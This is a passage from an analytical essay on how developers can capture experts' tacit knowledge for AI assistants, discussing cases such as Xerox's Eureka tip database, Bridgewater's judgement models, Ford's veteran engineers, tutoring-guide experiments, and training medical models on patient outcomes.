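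Even a good question sometimes fails to draw out what a worker knows. La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* describes how Monumental, a Dutch company that makes bricklaying robots, interviewed bricklayers, who tended to say they had always done it that way. Hours of video showed that they vibrate the hand slightly as they press a brick onto the mortar, which works the mortar into the brick's pores and strengthens the bond. The robots now do the same. The vibration is an example of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, since an observer with a camera could describe it in a sentence even though the bricklayers couldn't report it.

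Xerox collected its technicians' knowledge without interviewing them. *Communal knowledge sharing* (Whalen and Bobrow, 2011) describes how the company moved on from the expert system on technicians' laptops to a database called Eureka. From 1994, technicians could submit their own solutions to unfamiliar faults to Eureka as *tips*. Expert technicians whom their colleagues trusted checked every tip, and each tip carried its author's name.

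Whalen and Bobrow say that reputation was the greatest motivator and that Eureka saved Xerox over $100 million in service costs in a dozen years, though that figure comes from the system's builders. The story also warrants some caution because Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, discusses how it changed between Orr's study of the technicians and a later management case study.

Eureka suited knowledge that people could put into words and were proud of. It would capture less of what everyone takes for granted, since nobody gains a reputation by pointing out that a nurse should look at yesterday's readings. It would also miss the tip about the slow consultant, because few nurses would sign it.

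An assistant could search such a database along with the manual, but somebody or something must still judge which tip fits the fault, as the regress argument implies.

### Correcting a draft

People usually find it easier to recognise a mistake than to list everything that could go wrong. A nurse who tried to write down all she knows about blood pressure after an operation would leave a lot out, but she would object at once to the advice "98 is above 90, so check again in four hours".

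In the 1970s, Randall Davis built Teiresias, a program that helped experts correct the medical program Mycin. When an expert disagreed with Mycin's conclusion about a case, Teiresias traced the rules behind it and helped him change one or add another. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* contrasts this approach with programs that receive a set of data and then learn on their own.

Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a version for language models, which their company Pheo is developing. When a professional corrects a draft, the system stores the rejected and corrected texts as a pair. It retrieves these pairs when answering later requests, so a correction can take effect within hours, without retraining the model. Once enough pairs accumulate, developers can also train the model on them.

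Pairing a draft with an expert's correction shows what the expert preferred, but not why. Suppose a patient has a reading of 98, and the nurse replaces "check again in four hours" with "call the doctor". The assistant might learn that 98 is always alarming, which is wrong for a woman whose usual reading is 105. If the nurse adds "he usually runs at 150", the assistant has a condition to apply, and another nurse can check whether it is right. People sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, so recorded reasons still need to be tested.

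In Weber and Taneja's design, a person reviews every draft at first. The assistant may do a task alone only after the share of drafts needing correction has fallen below a set limit and a person has authorised the change. They point out the weakness themselves, which is that reviewers get complacent. Suppose one draft in five contains a mistake:

careful reviewer, who catches 90% of mistakes: 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of drafts corrected

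bored reviewer, who catches 40%: 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of drafts corrected

The correction rate has more than halved, but the assistant has not improved. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting checks to see whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

Their pilot provides very little evidence about whether corrections help, because the scoring took place before any human had corrected an answer. The average quality score rose from 0.72 with plain retrieval to 0.96 once the system had turned an expert's material into descriptions of method and style. But a language model assigned those scores, on 40 to 60 prompts.

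A bigger problem is that reviewers notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and doctors in that study who used an assistant still left good advice out of their plans. A reviewer might catch more omissions if she wrote down what she expected the draft to include before reading it.

Ford has tried something similar on a large scale. Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, reports that Ford had expected AI to produce high-quality results from its existing design requirements. That is close to asking an assistant to work from documents alone. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that many experienced engineers had left before Ford preserved what they knew.

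*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. They also run compulsory weekly reviews to find possible failures in a design before it reaches the factory.

Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality. The veterans may not have caused the rise, because Ford was also using AI to inspect parts through more than 1,000 cameras. If they did, their own design reviews may have mattered more than anything they taught the software. Ford was still having trouble with recalls, and expected over $1 billion in warranty and material costs for the year.

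### Learning from what experts decide

A model can learn from a record of an expert's many decisions even if the expert can't explain them, and it may become more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinicians' judgements of which patients were psychotic. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, presumably because, as Meehl argued, formulas are more consistent.

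In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to put experts' decisions into words. They used real tutoring chats in which a primary school pupil had made a maths mistake, such as answering 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. For each mistake they had a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide from the interviews.

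Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the chats and asked it to extract the experts' thinking, which it did in eight steps. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, about 90 for each kind of guidance. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring.

| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall from the experts' score |
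|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the chats | −0.09 |

The guide from the chats beat the one from the interviews by about half a point and brought the novices level with the experts. But the title overstates the result. The clear advantage was in caring, where the gap shrank by a further 0.82 points. For usefulness, the difference between the two guides could easily have been due to chance.

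GPT-4o's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". Nobody measured whether pupils learned more from such replies. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's scores, but they used the same definitions of usefulness and caring as GPT-4o.

The guide from the interviews may also have been hard for a beginner to use. Anyone can follow an instruction such as "Acknowledge the student's effort", but one of the guide's steps was to choose among ten strategies, which required some of the judgement that the guide was supposed to supply.

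In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General tips on correcting students, from two American colleges' websites, worked about as well overall as the guide from the chats, though replies based on the tips were less useful. When Cho and colleagues repeated this test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving the models the chats made no clear difference to the quality of the guides. Those models may already have learned from their training text most of what is useful in the chats.

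The investment firm Bridgewater Associates skipped the explanation and trained a model directly on judgements. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six jobs that its investors find trivial, such as deciding whether a news story matters to an investment professional. O'Connor, in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, a Financial Times column, reports that general models were right only about half the time, that better prompts didn't work, and that a specially trained model reached about 85%. The firm's own account of the prompts is different:

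| Method | Agreement with the firm's investors |
|---|---|
| General models, with a prompt that only stated the task | About 50% |
| General models, with instructions written by experts | Mid-70s, with a best score of 78.2% |
| Smaller model trained on labelled examples | 84.7% |

Most of the improvement came from experts writing down what they knew. They explained, for example, that news of a small company's stock market flotation is relevant to finance but uninteresting to Bridgewater, which invests according to the state of whole economies. Adding a label for "relevant but uninteresting" helped the models sort the articles. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which the experts could state once they had a reason to.

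Training then cut errors from 21.8% to 15.3%, a reduction of about 30%. This improvement may come from knowledge the experts couldn't put into words, though examples can also teach things that nobody bothered to mention.

The labels were also only partly expert judgements. Outside workers without the expertise made the first set, and many of their labels were wrong. Bridgewater trained a model on these labels and sent its experts only the examples where the model's label differed from the workers' label. This saves expensive expert time, but it misses any mistake the model learned from the workers.

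Bridgewater and Thinking Machines both had something to promote. Thinking Machines, whose training software Bridgewater used, published a nearly identical account, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The scores also measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors and don't show whether the investors were right.

Call centres have better data because they record results as well as decisions. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) explain in *Labor as Capital* that AI companies often ask a client for recordings of its best staff. The companies may label each transcript with the call's length and whether a top performer handled it, so that the model learns which workers to imitate.

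Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant of this kind as a company gradually introduced it to about 5,000 customer support staff. It suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. Those who had it resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker staff gained the most, while the best staff got only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This is stronger evidence than the tutoring scores because the customers and their problems were real. The pattern suggests that the assistant passed on what the best staff already knew, although beginners might gain most from any kind of help.

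Imitation copies bad habits too. A model trained on the Tanzanian clinicians' decisions would overdiagnose malaria, and one trained on the ward's charts would learn from the made-up two o'clock readings. Choosing whom to copy by results helps only if the results reflect skill, and a short call may instead reflect a customer who gave up.

The method also gives up one of the main advantages of a document-grounded assistant, which is that a doctor can open the guideline and check the passage behind an answer. There is no passage to check when the answer comes from a habit the model learned from thousands of examples.

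### What experts stand to lose

All these methods need experts to cooperate, or at least to let somebody watch. A clinical conversation also involves a patient, who may not want a company to record it. Weber and Taneja say that before developers start observing people, they must establish a lawful basis for it and the rights of those observed. According to La Nación, employees at Meta reacted strongly to a programme that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI.

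Workers who know what the recordings are for may also keep things back. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 employed Americans. More than 80% said they had at least some knowledge of dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their employer's documents and training materials, though people may overrate how much they know. The half who watched a video explaining that records of their work could train AI were then less willing to document what they did or to demonstrate it on a recording.

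In a later version of the study, researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. But survey answers aren't professional know-how, and nurses have reasons to share what they know that online survey-takers don't, such as their patients' welfare.

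Workers still have a reason to hold back what they know if their employer can later use it to replace them. In the first survey, 70% of respondents wanted an individual right to sell their work data. Cullen and colleagues argue that such a right could backfire and that workers would do better to bargain together. If ten technicians know the same trick, the company needs to buy it from only one, so each has a reason to sell cheaply before the others do.

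O'Connor makes a related point about trust. In the early twentieth century, Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches to record what factory workers knew. He then used the results to dictate how the workers did their jobs, and strikes followed. Xerox's technicians had much less to fear from contributing to Eureka, because it helped their colleagues and credited the contributors.

### Training on what happened to patients

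A model that perfectly copied the best doctors would also copy their mistakes. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI should learn much more from what happened to patients after treatment. Junior doctors spend years seeing the results of treatment, whereas language models learn mostly from what other people wrote about it. Of the general medical models Kaul and Khurshid surveyed, only small models that process coded medical events instead of language had training that clearly linked treatments to outcomes.

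They consider guidelines a poor *ground truth*, meaning the standard of correctness that developers train and test a model against. A guideline has to be simple enough for people to follow, and its committee seldom updates it. It also sets a general professional standard, so an answer based on it may be easy to defend but not the best for the patient.

The main example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and a habit of missing her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. She was taking another, furosemide, to treat the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. Doctors call this a *prescribing cascade*. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her regimen. OpenEvidence described its plan as guideline-directed, but the plan increased the furosemide and added more drugs. Two versions of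 ChatGPT for medical users also missed the cascade.

The case illustrates well how advice can fit the disease but not the patient. It supports training on outcomes less strongly. Swelling is a well-known side effect of diltiazem, so a doctor can recognise the cascade from ordinary pharmacology, and Kaul and Khurshid chose the case themselves.

Their experiment with drug labels is more convincing. Ivacaftor had cured one patient's inflamed pancreas, a use that its label doesn't cover. When Gemini had to check answers against the label, it accepted "ineffective" as correct for this patient. After the researchers added the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". Given the same report, it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose illness came from alcohol. So the model could reason well enough, and the mistake came from treating the label as complete.

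Kaul and Khurshid also question how much experts add to the documents when they judge an assistant's answers. In one OpenAI test, clinicians wrote the marking criteria, and about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts who grade in the abstract rely on the documents. If so, the corrections that developers collect from experts may repeat much of what the guidelines already say. But the two percentages measure different things, and some doctors depart from guidelines because they have forgotten them or never knew them.

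Kaul and Khurshid propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. The trials are essential because records alone can mislead. The records in the sepsis study, for example, could lead a model to treat low doses of fluid as a cause of death, when doctors may have given less fluid to the sickest patients.

This is a proposal, so it has no results yet. Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of patient records aren't ready for large-scale training and that the change may take years. They answer the privacy objection by saying that medical models already train on sensitive records. They also found only 16 reusable tests of treatment that relied on real outcomes among 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models.

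Data on outcomes could correct beliefs that a whole profession shares, which interviews and imitation can't do, but it can't make up for what nobody recorded. If nurses don't write down that a patient's hands are cold, the data can't reveal a link between cold hands and bleeding.

### Telling the assistant to ask

Developers can also instruct an assistant to check for what the document leaves out when someone asks a question. If the outsider types in 98, a good reply would say that 98 is above the sheet's threshold, but that relying on the threshold assumes 98 is close to the patient's usual reading. It would ask for the patient's last few readings and tell the outsider to fetch a nurse now if he can't find them.

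For facts about one patient, this is often the only method that can work, because no expert or database has them in advance. In the earlier invented example, an assistant limited to its passages had a 36% chance of failing, partly because it had an 80% chance of not asking. If an instruction halved that 80%, the chance of failure would halve too:

0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

There is little direct evidence that an instruction would have such a large effect. The models in the blood cancer study had been told they could request more information, but they still stopped too early. In NOHARM, prompting for thoroughness improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

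The instruction "Ask if anything important is missing" leaves the model to judge what is important, which is the judgement the documents omit. "Before commenting on a blood pressure, ask for the last three readings" is much easier to follow, but someone has to think of it. Interviews with experts may be most useful for collecting such questions, because the same short question applies on every ward even though each patient's usual blood pressure is different.

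A busy nurse who has to answer six questions before getting any advice will stop using the assistant, or enter "normal" for all six without checking. Developers could record how often each question changes the advice and drop the ones that almost never do, unless missing the rare exception would be dangerous.

Referring the user to a person works only if somebody is available and the user knows how to reach them. On this ward, the hospital would have to put the night doctor's number in the assistant's instructions and keep it up to date.
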